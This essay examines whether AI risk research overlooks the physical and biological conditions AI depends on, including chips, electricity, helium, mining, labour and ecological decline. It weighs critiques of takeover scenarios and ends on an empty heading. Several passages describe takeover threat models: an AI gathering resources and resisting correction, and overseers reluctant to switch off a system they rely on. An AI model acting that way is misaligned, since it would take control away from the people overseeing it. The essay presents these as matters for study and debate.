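# Whether AI risk research neglects the physical and biological conditions AI depends on

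## What AI depends on, and the three charges of neglect

AI risk research studies how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and how to prevent either. Much of the work concerns how software behaves, including what AI systems can do, what goals they end up with and whether people can still correct them. But software runs on machines, and the machines need electricity, factories, mines, workers and a planet those workers can live on. A number of critics hold that risk researchers neglect these material preconditions. Some think the neglect makes the danger look bigger than it is, some think it makes the danger look smaller, and some mainly object to where the attention and money go.

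### One answer, traced back to the mine

A chatbot uses very little electricity to answer a short question. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 published estimates, gives a figure of 0.34 watt-hours (Wh), with a range from 0.16 to 0.99. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of 0.24 Wh and 0.26 millilitres of cooling water, about five drops, for the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant. Neither figure covers training, the long computation that produces the model. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), an overview for the research group Epoch AI, includes a share of the energy used to develop the model and gets about 0.6 Wh, still less than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds.

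Harder tasks use much more energy. Bahi puts one job for a coding agent, a program that calls the model many times to work through a software task, at 150 Wh. The paper also gives a way to convert individual use into total power. If a billion people each use E watt-hours a day, the average draw is E/24 gigawatts, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Ten short answers per person a day would then take about a seventh of a reactor's output, while one coding job per person a day would take the output of six reactors.

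The answer comes from a data centre, a building full of server racks. AI chips account for 58% of the 0.24 Wh that Google measured. The rest goes to ordinary processors and memory, idle machines kept ready for surges in demand, cooling, and power conversion. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, one of the largest sites, will use as much electricity as the population of Seattle, take up more land than 450 soccer fields, and cost $32 billion. Building such sites also requires electricians, welders and construction specialists. The staffing company Randstad analysed more than 150 million US job postings from 2022 to 2026 and found that demand for these workers had risen by roughly 30%, while slightly more workers were leaving the trades than young people were entering them, ConstructConnect News reported.

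Data centres depend on power plants. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) counted 485 terawatt-hours of data-centre consumption in 2025 and projected about 950 by 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. These totals include data centres that don't serve AI. American developers have begun to install gas turbines on site where a grid connection takes too long, though turbines are now scarce. Ostrovsky reports that after the company xAI did this for its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, levels of nitrogen dioxide, a gas that aggravates respiratory disease, spiked in the surrounding neighbourhoods.

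The chips come from far fewer places than the electricity does. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Yet one company, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) identifies two more bottlenecks. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the fast memory used in the chip packages, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuit patterns.

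Chip factories need large amounts of electricity, as well as helium to cool silicon wafers. TSMC used around 8% of Taiwan's electricity in 2024, and the island gets about a third of its electricity from natural gas, which arrives by ship. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, shipping through the Strait of Hormuz mostly stopped, which put supplies of both natural gas and helium in doubt. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) found that Taiwan's chipmakers had bought nearly 88% of their imported rare gases from Qatar the year before. In November, Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) still put the loss at about 30% of world helium supply.

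Even so, Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), written that April, judged a halt in AI chip production unlikely. Electricity costs TSMC less than 3% of its revenue, so the company can pay several times the usual price, and chipmakers can outbid most other buyers of helium. Buyers did find other sellers. *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026) reported that American helium led in all three markets by July. This is decent evidence that the supply chain adapts to shortages before it fails, at least when a shortage means higher prices. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of a long blackout or a war in Taiwan.

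AI also depends on mining. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the metals in a server, from aluminium and copper in bulk to smaller amounts of tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, and links each to environmental harm. In *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence*, Tubaro (2025) traces some of these materials across borders and finds a parallel flow of human work. Madagascar, for instance, sends raw materials to Japan and South Korea and sells "data work" to France. Data workers record and label the examples from which a model learns, check its output, and sometimes do the software's job when it fails. A chatbot depends on these workers as much as on the turbines that generate its electricity, but the workers are much less visible. Most have no job security.

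So the short answer rests on five preconditions:

- **Energy**: the electricity for data centres and chip factories, and the fuel behind it.
- **Hardware**: chips, memory, servers, cooling equipment and the buildings around them.
- **Supply chains**: the mines, ships, specialist firms and trade routes that bring the parts together.
- **Labour**: everyone from the miner and the electrician to the chip engineer and the data worker.
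- **Living systems**: the crops, soils, fresh water, clean air and tolerable climate that keep those people alive.

The conditions AI depends on overlap a good deal. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the same electricity causes carbon emissions at the power plant and uses up water both there and in the data centre's cooling system. Living systems differ from the rest because AI depends on harvests mainly to feed its workers. If machines ever replaced those workers, most of that dependence would end.

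### The argument under attack

The standard argument of AI risk research has four steps. First, AI systems take over more and more AI research, so each generation helps build the next and progress speeds up. Second, this leads to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Third, the superintelligence has different goals from ours, because developers train a system by rewarding its behaviour and have no reliable way to choose, or even check, the goals it develops. Fourth, a system with almost any goal will achieve it better by staying switched on and gathering resources, which gives it a reason to resist correction, and a system far more capable than its overseers is likely to succeed. An AI takeover occurs when AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes, whether or not humanity dies out.

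Researchers who accept the outline disagree about how certain it is and how soon it could happen. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a critical review of 81 papers, cites the philosopher Leonard Dung, who argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, and others who doubt that anyone can forecast such things. The worry has long since spread beyond academia. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, gathered signatures from scientists and company heads for a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

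Physical conditions matter to this argument in at least two ways. Automated research needs chips and electricity for its experiments, so a shortage of either could slow or end the speed-up. An AI system that had escaped human control would also still need people or machines to keep the power plants running.

### Three charges

The charge of implausibility is that risk scenarios are unrealistic because they ignore physical limits. Bareis and colleagues found almost no discussion of material conditions in the papers they read, and one of their few exceptions is the philosopher David Thorstad. Thorstad argues that the expected intelligence explosion assumes a kind of growth that cannot last, because transistors get harder to shrink and new ideas take more and more effort to find. On his view, improvement eventually runs into "resource constraints and the laws of physics".

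Critics who make the charge of incompleteness start from the same physical facts but draw the opposite conclusion, that risk research misses dangers arising from AI's material preconditions or from their decline. A government that can oversee powerful AI systems in stable times may be unable to do so during a food crisis or when the power supply is failing. The war with Iran gave a small example of a related danger, attacks on data centres. Epoch AI noted that Iran struck Oracle and Amazon data centres in the Gulf states, disrupting Amazon's service. Those data centres did not house AI, but the ones that do are no harder to find.

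Another charge is misplaced priority, the claim that concern with superintelligence draws attention and money away from AI's material harms, such as air pollution in Memphis and low pay for data workers. Bareis and colleagues make a similar argument that also covers social and political harms. They reason that politicians and the public have limited attention, so focusing on one imagined future leaves less for other problems. Whether this charge is right doesn't depend only on how likely an AI takeover is. A real danger can still receive more than its share of attention and money, and an improbable one can still justify precautions, just as people insure their houses against fires they don't expect.

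The first two charges have opposite implications for the size of the risk. If physical limits will stop AI well short of superintelligence, the danger is smaller than risk researchers believe, but if a deteriorating planet makes AI systems harder to oversee, the danger is larger. A critic who makes both charges needs to reconcile them, perhaps by arguing that they concern different dangers. Takeover by a superintelligence could become less likely while accidents and conflicts involving ordinary AI become more likely. The critic would then have to say which effect is bigger, and showing that AI risk research ignores the physical world does not settle that.

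The charges of implausibility and misplaced priority are also in some tension. Data centres account for less than 1% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, according to the IEA figure that Ostrovsky quotes, and AI accounts for only part of that. AI's physical footprint becomes a leading global problem mostly if the industry keeps growing for many years. But a critic who expects physical limits to stop AI's growth soon should expect them to stop the growth of its footprint too. Bareis and colleagues make both charges, but they avoid most of this difficulty because the harms they stress (corporate power, dependence on privately owned infrastructure, the policing of vulnerable groups) already exist and don't depend on further growth. The same is true of local pollution, but an argument based on AI's future share of the world's energy or minerals does depend on that growth.

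### What "undermine" could mean

Critics say that risk researchers have paid too little attention to the physical and biological conditions AI depends on. Whether this neglect, if real, undermines the concern with superintelligence depends on which of three claims the critics are making.

The strongest charge is that AI risk research reaches a false conclusion, because AI takeover will never happen. To show this, a critic needs a permanent limit that takes effect before AI becomes capable or independent enough to take over. Even a severe shortage isn't enough if it is temporary. The IEA expects the current shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last through at least the end of 2027, which makes data centres harder to build but isn't evidence that AI will be limited in 2040.

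A weaker claim is that AI risk research has the timing wrong. Scarce memory, slow grid connections and a shortage of trained electricians are all good evidence for this. A ten-year delay would not refute the standard argument, but it would matter because it would give researchers and governments ten more years to work on the problem.

The last claim is that the research effort is badly divided. This could be true even if every step of the standard argument were correct and its timing were right. For example, hundreds of people might study the goals of AI systems while nobody studies what happens to those systems when the grid fails. Because the claim is about people and budgets, facts about transistors alone cannot prove it.

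Much of the quarrel therefore comes down to matters of fact:

1. Do risk researchers really leave the material preconditions out, and does talk of superintelligence really take attention away from AI's present harms? The charge of misplaced priority stands or falls here.
2. How long will AI need human workers? An AI system that kills or loses the people who maintain it destroys itself, unless it has become what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, able with its machines to survive and multiply if every human died.
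3. How quickly could robots and automated factories build more of themselves? If the answer is a few years, dependence on human industry is a brief delay. If it is many decades, the timing of the standard argument is badly off.
4. Do electricity, chips and minerals set a ceiling on AI or only a price, and who is in a position to turn the supply off?
5. How far can living systems decline before the decline changes what AI does, or what people can do about it? The charge of incompleteness needs an answer to this one more than to any of the others.

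## The case that AI safety research assumes a stable planet

AI safety research covers AI takeover as well as the reliability and misuse of ordinary systems. Critics' strongest argument that this research is incomplete is that nearly all of it assumes AI will operate in a world much like today's, with functioning governments, steady electricity and open trade routes. Critics think these conditions are deteriorating. If they are right, a system that passes every test now could become dangerous later without any change to the system itself.

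### Earth, labour, data and energy

Kate Crawford's book *Atlas of AI* (2021) is the best-known account of AI as a physical industry. It describes AI as a product of earth (the minerals and energy behind the machines), labour (the people who sort and label examples) and data (the records of human life that those people process). Tubaro takes this further with the "dual footprint", the degree to which AI producers fail to maintain the social systems, economic structures and environmental conditions that keep production going. Data work, for example, pays so badly that workers' families and local employers cover part of its cost, while mining sets off conflicts in the regions that supply the metals. An industry that operates this way may eventually run short of workers or ore. Tubaro's analysis is mostly conceptual, though, and gives no estimate of when that would happen.

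A more general version of the complaint comes from ecological economics, a field that treats the economy as a physical system. The standard model of growth explains output (Y) by capital (K), labour (L) and a term for technology (A):

Y = A · f(K, L)

The standard economic model leaves energy out because it is cheap. In the model, an input's effect on output is roughly proportional to its share of total costs. If energy makes up 5% of costs, losing a tenth of the energy supply should lower output by only about 0.5%. Ecological economists find this hard to believe, since a factory without electricity produces nothing, however many machines and workers it has. Defenders of the model can answer that the rule only holds for small changes, and that energy's share of costs rises quickly when energy becomes scarce.

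Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, whose work in the 1970s shaped the field, based his case on thermodynamics. Production turns concentrated, orderly resources such as coal and rich ore into waste heat and scattered metal, and money can't reverse the process. This description is hard to dispute, but it makes a weak prediction, because sunlight supplies fresh usable energy every day and the argument includes no estimate of the level at which, or the century in which, an economy runs into trouble.

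Robert Ayres and Benjamin Warr tried to measure the dependence instead. They added a third input, useful work (U), which is the part of the energy supply that actually moves, heats or lights something after losses:

Y = f(K, L, U), where U = energy supplied × efficiency of conversion

Ayres and Warr found a correlation of close to 0.9 between useful work and economic output over the twentieth century. Including useful work in the equation also let them explain most American growth up to the 1970s without a large unexplained contribution from "technology". But any two quantities that rise for a century will correlate, and causation runs both ways here, because richer people buy more energy. The equation also leaves a way out of scarcity, since useful work can grow while the energy supply stays flat if conversion gets more efficient. Ayres and Warr give good reason to expect that a lasting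 energy shortage would hurt more than the standard model predicts, but they don't show that one is coming.

### The argument step by step

Applied to AI safety, these ideas lead to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. The physical systems that support the economy are weakening. Mines dig poorer ore, new oil costs more to extract, and forests, soils and oceans are getting worse at absorbing carbon dioxide.
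2. AI adds to the load, because its data centres increase their electricity use much faster than other consumers do, and because its hardware needs some of the same metals as wind turbines and electric cars.
3. AI safety research takes working institutions, available energy and intact supply chains for granted.
4. Therefore, safety guarantees that researchers work out under those assumptions may fail when the assumptions do.

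A guarantee here means any good reason to trust an AI system, such as a test it has passed, a human who monitors it, or a regulator who can order a company to withdraw it.

The trends behind the opening premise also reinforce each other. Poorer ore takes more energy to process, which raises emissions as long as most of that energy comes from fossil fuels. A hotter climate then damages the water supplies and soils that mines and farms rely on. People who make this argument therefore object to treating each shortage as a separate problem with its own technical fix.

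The argument requires only that governments become poorer, busier and less willing to cooperate, not that civilisation collapses. Groups such as the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters study how people could survive and rebuild after a global catastrophe, whereas this argument concerns a long deterioration before any catastrophe, during which companies go on building more powerful AI.

The argument doesn't strictly need its second premise either. Even if AI ran on free energy and used no metal, it would be harder to control in a world declining for other reasons. The premise about AI's own footprint adds urgency and gives AI companies some responsibility for the problem.

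Critics of AI safety research point to the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of the field's priorities that leaves out energy and materials. They attribute the gap to training, not bad faith, because most safety researchers studied mathematics, computer science or philosophy, which don't cover subjects like ore grades. But a research agenda can omit a subject without assuming that all will go well with it. Car engineers, for example, can ignore the supply of road salt without assuming that roads will always be clear of snow. The critics need to show that safety researchers' conclusions depend on a stable planet, and so far they have mostly shown that the research agenda doesn't mention energy and materials. Safety researchers have hardly responded.

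### How strong is the evidence of decline?

Copper is the usual example of a declining resource. An ore's grade is the share of it that is metal, so a mine has to dig and crush 200 tonnes of ore for each tonne of copper at a grade of 0.5%, and 250 tonnes at 0.4%. Calvo, Mudd and colleagues (2016) compared copper mines around the world and found that average grades had fallen by about a quarter in ten years. Over the same period, the mines' energy use rose by 46% and their output by 30%, so each tonne of copper took about 12% more energy to produce.

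That is a real increase in cost, but it doesn't mean copper is running out. S&P Global reports a much smaller decline in ore grades across the whole copper industry, 7.5% since 2012. Grades have fallen partly because larger machines and higher prices make it worth mining rock that companies once left in the ground. The US Geological Survey's estimate of world copper reserves has roughly tripled since 2000, despite continued mining. Falling grades are decent evidence that producing metals will take more energy and leave more waste, but they give little reason to think anyone will have to do without copper.

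Land and oceans together absorb roughly half of the carbon dioxide that people emit. In 2023 the amount in the atmosphere grew 86% faster than in the year before, even though emissions from fossil fuels had risen by less than 1%. Ke, Ciais and colleagues (2024) attributed much of the difference to land absorbing far less than usual. The land sink was at its weakest since 2003, not since measurements began in 1958, as some accounts say. The 1958 record is for the growth of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

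An El Niño had begun in 2023, and these periodic warmings of the Pacific dry out tropical forests and regularly weaken the land sink. Carbon dioxide rose even faster in 2024, by 3.5 parts per million according to the World Meteorological Organization. Then the El Niño ended, and the Global Carbon Project estimated that the land sink recovered in 2025. But climate change is also weakening the land and ocean sinks more slowly, and the same project attributes about 8% of the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide since 1960 to this weakening. A critic would make a stronger case by citing that less dramatic number than the one from 2023.

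The most disputed evidence concerns the metals needed to replace fossil fuels. In 2021 Simon Michaux of the Geological Survey of Finland estimated how much copper, lithium, cobalt, nickel and rare earths a fully electrified energy system would need, and concluded that the world could not mine them in time. The think tank Carbon Tracker replied that he had greatly overestimated the need for batteries, partly by assuming battery types that manufacturers were already abandoning. It also pointed out that the minerals for the transition weigh about 300 times less than the fossil fuels they would replace.

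Michaux's supporters have a point when they object that this compares refined metal with raw fuel. If every transition mineral came from ore as poor as today's copper ore, with 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal, the advantage would shrink from 300 times to 1.5 times. But a fair comparison would also count the large amount of rock that coal miners move to reach the coal. Carbon Tracker accepted that there are bottlenecks and that a few countries control much of the supply. These are reasons to expect delays and high prices rather than failure, so some supporters are wrong to claim that both sides now agree the minerals cannot be mined by 2050.

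Neither calculation included AI, and supporters of the argument rightly say that someone should add the demands together. The little evidence available suggests that AI's share of the minerals would be small. Tubaro cites a study by Berthelot and colleagues (2024), which found that running one generative AI service for a year took minerals and metals equivalent to the production of 5,659 smartphones, while manufacturers sell more than a billion a year. Almost all of those minerals and metals were for users' own devices and web servers. The study's figure looks dated given the current building boom. But Tubaro also reports a 2021 IEA projection that world mineral demand would double by 2040 under existing policies and quadruple with faster decarbonisation, so the energy transition was set to strain mineral supplies with or without AI.

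AI may do more environmental damage through the industries that adopt it than through its direct use of energy and water. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), an expert assessment by the German Informatics Society, examines this wider damage. It defines systemic environmental risks as large-scale harms to the climate, biodiversity, fresh water and other natural systems that arise mainly from the way AI becomes part of existing industries. The assessment draws on a literature review from the summer of 2025 and subsequent interviews with six experts, two each on farming, oil and gas, and waste sorting.

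The framework has three levels. The first is a set of conditions: a few dominant firms, weak regulation, pressure for growth, and secrecy about how AI systems work. These conditions set off the second level, mechanisms that spread harm. One example is the rebound effect, in which a more efficient process becomes cheaper and people use more of it. The third level is the resulting damage to nature and to people's ability to cope with that damage.

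The oil industry shows how the levels connect. One interviewee described how India's state oil company used AI to choose three drilling sites and found oil or gas at all of them. Another feared that AI would keep oil companies competitive for longer and so delay the move to other fuels. Both expected AI to do more for extraction than for climate goals, although they also mentioned benefits such as detecting methane leaks. If they are right, emissions from the oil that AI helps to find could exceed those from the electricity AI uses. Schön and colleagues don't estimate these emissions, and their assessment identifies ways AI could cause harm without measuring how much harm each could cause. They acknowledge that their review wasn't systematic, that one author selected the literature, and that the interviews only illustrate the framework.

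### Three ways an unstable world could change the risk

If living systems and supply chains get somewhat worse, whether AI becomes more dangerous depends on how that affects AI developers, the people who oversee them, and everyone else's dependence on the technology.

The argument also depends heavily on timing. Ore grades and carbon sinks change over decades, while many risk researchers worry about the next few years. A slow decline can't do much to the oversight of a superintelligence that arrives in 2030, but it could do a lot if superintelligence takes until 2060. Sudden shocks, such as a war that closes a shipping route or a harvest that fails in several exporting countries at once, could come in any year. The argument would be stronger if it relied more on these shocks and less on long trends.

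A shortage of the resources AI depends on would most obviously slow its development, giving researchers more time to solve the safety problems. Environmental decline would reduce AI risk in this way, which complicates the argument that safety research is incomplete because it ignores the planet's condition.

But AI companies may be among the last to run short of resources. During the helium shortage of 2026, chipmakers stayed in business because they could outbid most other buyers. Hospitals, which need helium for MRI scanners, have less money to spend on it. The same could happen with electricity, copper or water in a dry region. A moderate shortage could therefore barely affect AI development while making the rest of society poorer. Only a shortage so severe that money can't fix it would slow AI developers more than it weakens the institutions meant to oversee them.

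The argument relies mostly on the route through weaker oversight. Rehak's opinion piece *On the (im)possibility of sustainable artificial intelligence* (2024) argues that ecological decline directly magnifies inequality, poverty, hunger and war, and that scarcity fuels conflict. For the link between scarcity and conflict, he cites Abel and colleagues (2019), who are more cautious. They examined where asylum seekers came from and found that drought had made armed conflict more likely in Western Asia between 2010 and 2012, when many countries there were already in political upheaval. They concluded that the effect was limited to particular times and places. Drought seems to lead to conflict more where governments are already unstable than where they are stable.

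Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so a drought that brings down a weak state elsewhere does little directly to the agencies that supervise them. It could still affect those agencies indirectly, through refugees, food prices, or a dispute between great powers over resources. Governments under pressure tend to cut whatever seems least urgent, and tests for a danger that hasn't yet materialised are easy to cut. An AI company that offers to help with the emergency will also find it easier to get exemptions from the rules. These steps are plausible, but no one has measured any of them.

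Some safety guarantees would be much more vulnerable to environmental disruption than others. Bad weather doesn't change the goals an AI system acquired in training. A proof that a system would never resist correction would still hold in a famine, but current methods offer nothing close to such a proof. They consist largely of tests under conditions that resemble normal use, backed up by human monitoring, and both can become less reliable when conditions change.

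A researcher told Schön and colleagues that a waste-sorting model trained at one American recycling plant failed at another nearby because the rubbish was different. An AI system that learned to run a power grid from twenty ordinary summers has the same problem when a summer is unlike any of them. Rehak notes that AI systems need large amounts of valid, up-to-date data, which is harder to supply when the world is changing quickly. It gets harder still if governments stop collecting the data, which the farming and biodiversity experts in the German assessment both said was happening.

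Finally, people under pressure may hand more decisions over to AI. When water or electricity runs short, someone has to ration it minute by minute, and software can do this faster and often better than a human operator. Schön and colleagues find AI already at work in power grids, water distribution, farming and traffic control. Once AI takes over a job, the staff who did it leave or forget how, which makes it hard to go back. The expert on food security worried that farmers would stop using traditional techniques and then suffer when the technology was "taken away". Many sectors also build on the same few models, so a single flaw could cause failures in all of them at once.

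Reliance of this kind also matters to the standard argument about AI takeover, which concerns whether people could still correct or switch off a system that misbehaves. An operator who would shut down a faulty system on an ordinary day may hesitate in a heatwave if that system is keeping the hospitals cool and nobody remembers how to run the grid by hand. The system's usefulness is enough to make people put up with it, even if it has no plan to resist correction.

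AI could also make societies more resilient, for instance by forecasting floods or spotting crop disease early. Whether reliance on AI raises or lowers the danger probably depends on practical matters, such as whether a water company keeps its manual controls and trains people to use them. Safety research could readily study these matters, and drawing attention to them may be the argument's most useful contribution.

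### AI as the cause of the instability

Philosophers have already written about societies that become too fragile to handle AI, but in their accounts AI itself causes the fragility. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A decisive catastrophe is sudden and has a single cause, usually a superintelligence that escapes control. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions, each survivable alone, wear down a society's ability to recover until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

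Kasirzadeh borrows the mechanism from systems analysis, the study of how parts of a complex system affect each other. She applies it to the economy, politics and the military, all of which use AI. A disturbance in one place, such as an error in one AI model, spreads to connected systems, and feedback loops make it larger. Eventually the whole system passes a threshold and changes abruptly.

Her main example is a scenario set in 2040 in which automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Criminals have taken over household devices and use them to attack infrastructure, surveillance is everywhere, and fake images are so common that people no longer trust what they see. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash during the blackouts, riots break out, and false stories make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy at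 home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed many times without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier one, and gives the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of how quickly a local problem becomes a global one. The pandemic is evidence that interconnection makes a worldwide crisis more likely, but not that it makes the crisis permanent. Vaccines spread through the same connected world, and most economies recovered within a few years. The blackouts in her scenario would also shut down the data centres, leaving a ruined society with very little AI. That differs from an AI takeover, which is a reason to count the two outcomes separately.

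Other philosophers have used the distinction too. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses it to argue that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's model of how humanity might survive AI needs to be more complicated and include a wider range of causes.

Kasirzadeh's account hardly mentions physical decline. She lists the energy consumption of AI training among its social risks, but the scenario leaves it out, and the societies of 2040 deteriorate because of what AI does to information, jobs and rights. Physical decline would be easy to add, though, because she allows that events outside the system could deliver the final shock. If a heatwave rather than a cyberattack brought down the grids, the rest of the story could unfold in the same way. Physical decline and the harms from AI could even worsen each other. A public that no longer believes official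 warnings copes badly with a drought, and a government struggling with a drought has less time for AI. Kasirzadeh cites a small historical case of a crisis adding to AI risks, the sociologist David Lyon's account of how emergency measures during the pandemic sped up the adoption of AI surveillance.

Her proposals for governing AI also show where an unstable world would do the most harm. For accumulative risks, she recommends many separate bodies that each watch one sector and share what they learn, as financial regulators do. Such a network could lose a few members and still work. For decisive risks, she recommends something closer to nuclear arms control, with international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict rules for developers and a joint plan for emergencies. This would require rival governments to admit each other's inspectors, and countries in a dispute over fuel or water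 are less likely to agree to that.

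## The case that takeover scenarios ignore physical limits

Most critics who call takeover scenarios implausible are willing to suppose that AI will one day match or exceed human intelligence. They doubt that it could reach that level as fast as risk researchers expect, or that greater intelligence would make up for a lack of ore, factories and soldiers.

### Will progress keep speeding up?

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives the most thorough academic version of the charge. Thorstad argues against the idea that self-improving AI systems will quickly become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. He grants, for the sake of argument, that "general intelligence" is a coherent concept and that AI might approach the human level, but he disputes the predicted rate of growth.

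If AI's intelligence grew by 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. Neither looks much like an explosion, so defenders of an intelligence explosion usually assume hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before and intelligence becomes infinite on a definite date. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad wants very strong evidence for such growth, because rapid growth so often levels off. A famous 1960 model extrapolated the growth of the world's population to infinity in 2026. The actual population is about eight billion, and the UN projection that Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

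Thorstad's evidence that good ideas get harder to find comes from fields such as medicine and chip-making. American regulators approved more than forty drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Chip research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept up Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, only by devoting far more money and labour to it. Thorstad argues that using AI systems as researchers wouldn't avoid the problem, because the easy discoveries are already gone.

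But unlike human researchers, AI systems that do research can do more of it with each improved generation. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability requires twice as much research as the last. If each doubling also triples the research that AI systems can do in a month, every doubling takes two-thirds as long as the previous one, and progress speeds up even though ideas are getting harder to find. If each doubling raises their monthly research by only half, every doubling takes a third longer and progress slows down. Thorstad acknowledges that some models of an intelligence explosion already allow for diminishing returns. The disagreement is then about whether AI's research capacity grows faster than the research each doubling requires, which figures on drug approvals can't settle.

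His point about bottlenecks is more directly physical. If a share p of a process becomes s times faster and the rest doesn't change, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes nine-tenths of the work almost instantaneous, the whole process gets only ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, chip factories, specialised equipment and a lot of electricity, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these will become thousands of times more efficient overnight. He is surely right. But a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of progress into a year, so the argument counts much more against scenarios that last hours or days than against those that last years.

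Thorstad also doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to computing power. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites Thompson and colleagues (2022), who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear improvements in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. The evidence from games, at least, is weaker than it looks, because chess ratings use a logarithmic scale. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating means an exponential rise in those odds.

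The hardware argument has held up poorly since 2024, because the supply of computing power for AI hasn't slowed down along with progress in transistors. Thorstad reported that most forecasters either expected Moore's law to end within the decade or thought it already had. Tightly packed circuits overheat, a new chip factory costs billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. All of this may be true of transistors, but Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. Companies got around the limit by designing chips specifically for AI and buying far more of them.

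AI research has not slowed down either. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how forecasters responded. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought its dates forward, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months.

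Thorstad could answer with an argument he originally used against the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers had argued that small differences in ability can have large results, since Alan Turing invented the computer while an average person invented nothing important. Thorstad replied that one episode from the early days of a field can't show that growth will continue through many rounds of improvement. He could say the same of a burst of faster progress at one company, but his case now depends on a slowdown that hasn't begun.

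It also sets a very high bar, since a system could be dangerous long before it was a thousand times more intelligent than a person. In Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, a podcast interview from October 2025, Thorstad complained that people who retreat to this kind of "weak" version of the hypothesis have changed the subject, and that the new claim needs its own discussion. That seems fair, but it means that refuting the original hypothesis doesn't show that an AI takeover is implausible.

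### How fast will people put AI to use?

Even a very capable AI system has little effect until somebody uses it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) on this gap between invention and use. They expect AI's benefits and risks to come mainly from deployment, so they think their argument holds even if the underlying methods improve arbitrarily fast.

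Narayanan and Kapoor draw their evidence from areas where mistakes do serious harm. They compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, for instance in criminal justice and insurance. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. One reason for caution is that complex models can fail in unexpected ways. A tool that the company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

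Physical testing also takes time. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned in a few hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars needed more than twenty years, because each round of road tests could be only somewhat more ambitious than the last. Some knowledge, such as whether a drug works, requires experiments on people, and societies limit how fast anyone can run them. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

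*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the forecasters' reply from AI Futures Project, argues that the most aggressive users set the pace, not the most cautious. A hospital may take years to install a sepsis tool, but its doctors can open ChatGPT at any time, and the reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions. The users who matter most in the group's forecasts are AI companies, governments and militaries. AI companies face few rules about using their own models and use them well, so slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't delay their research. The forecasters conclude that self-driving cars took so long because current AI learns inefficiently from data, which could change. Teenagers, by contrast, learn to drive in a few months, some with only ten or twenty hours at the wheel.

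The AI Futures Project has the stronger argument about office work and AI research. The figures on working hours predate coding agents that can handle tasks that take a programmer several hours, and METR's findings suggest that at least one AI company has sped up its research with its own models. The two sides are closer on physical industry. The reply acknowledges that there are more barriers there, especially where using AI means building robots and refitting factories, and says only that they can be overcome with AI's help. The point about teenage drivers doesn't address these barriers, because faster learning doesn't remove the need to build the car.

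### Robots and factories in *AI 2027*

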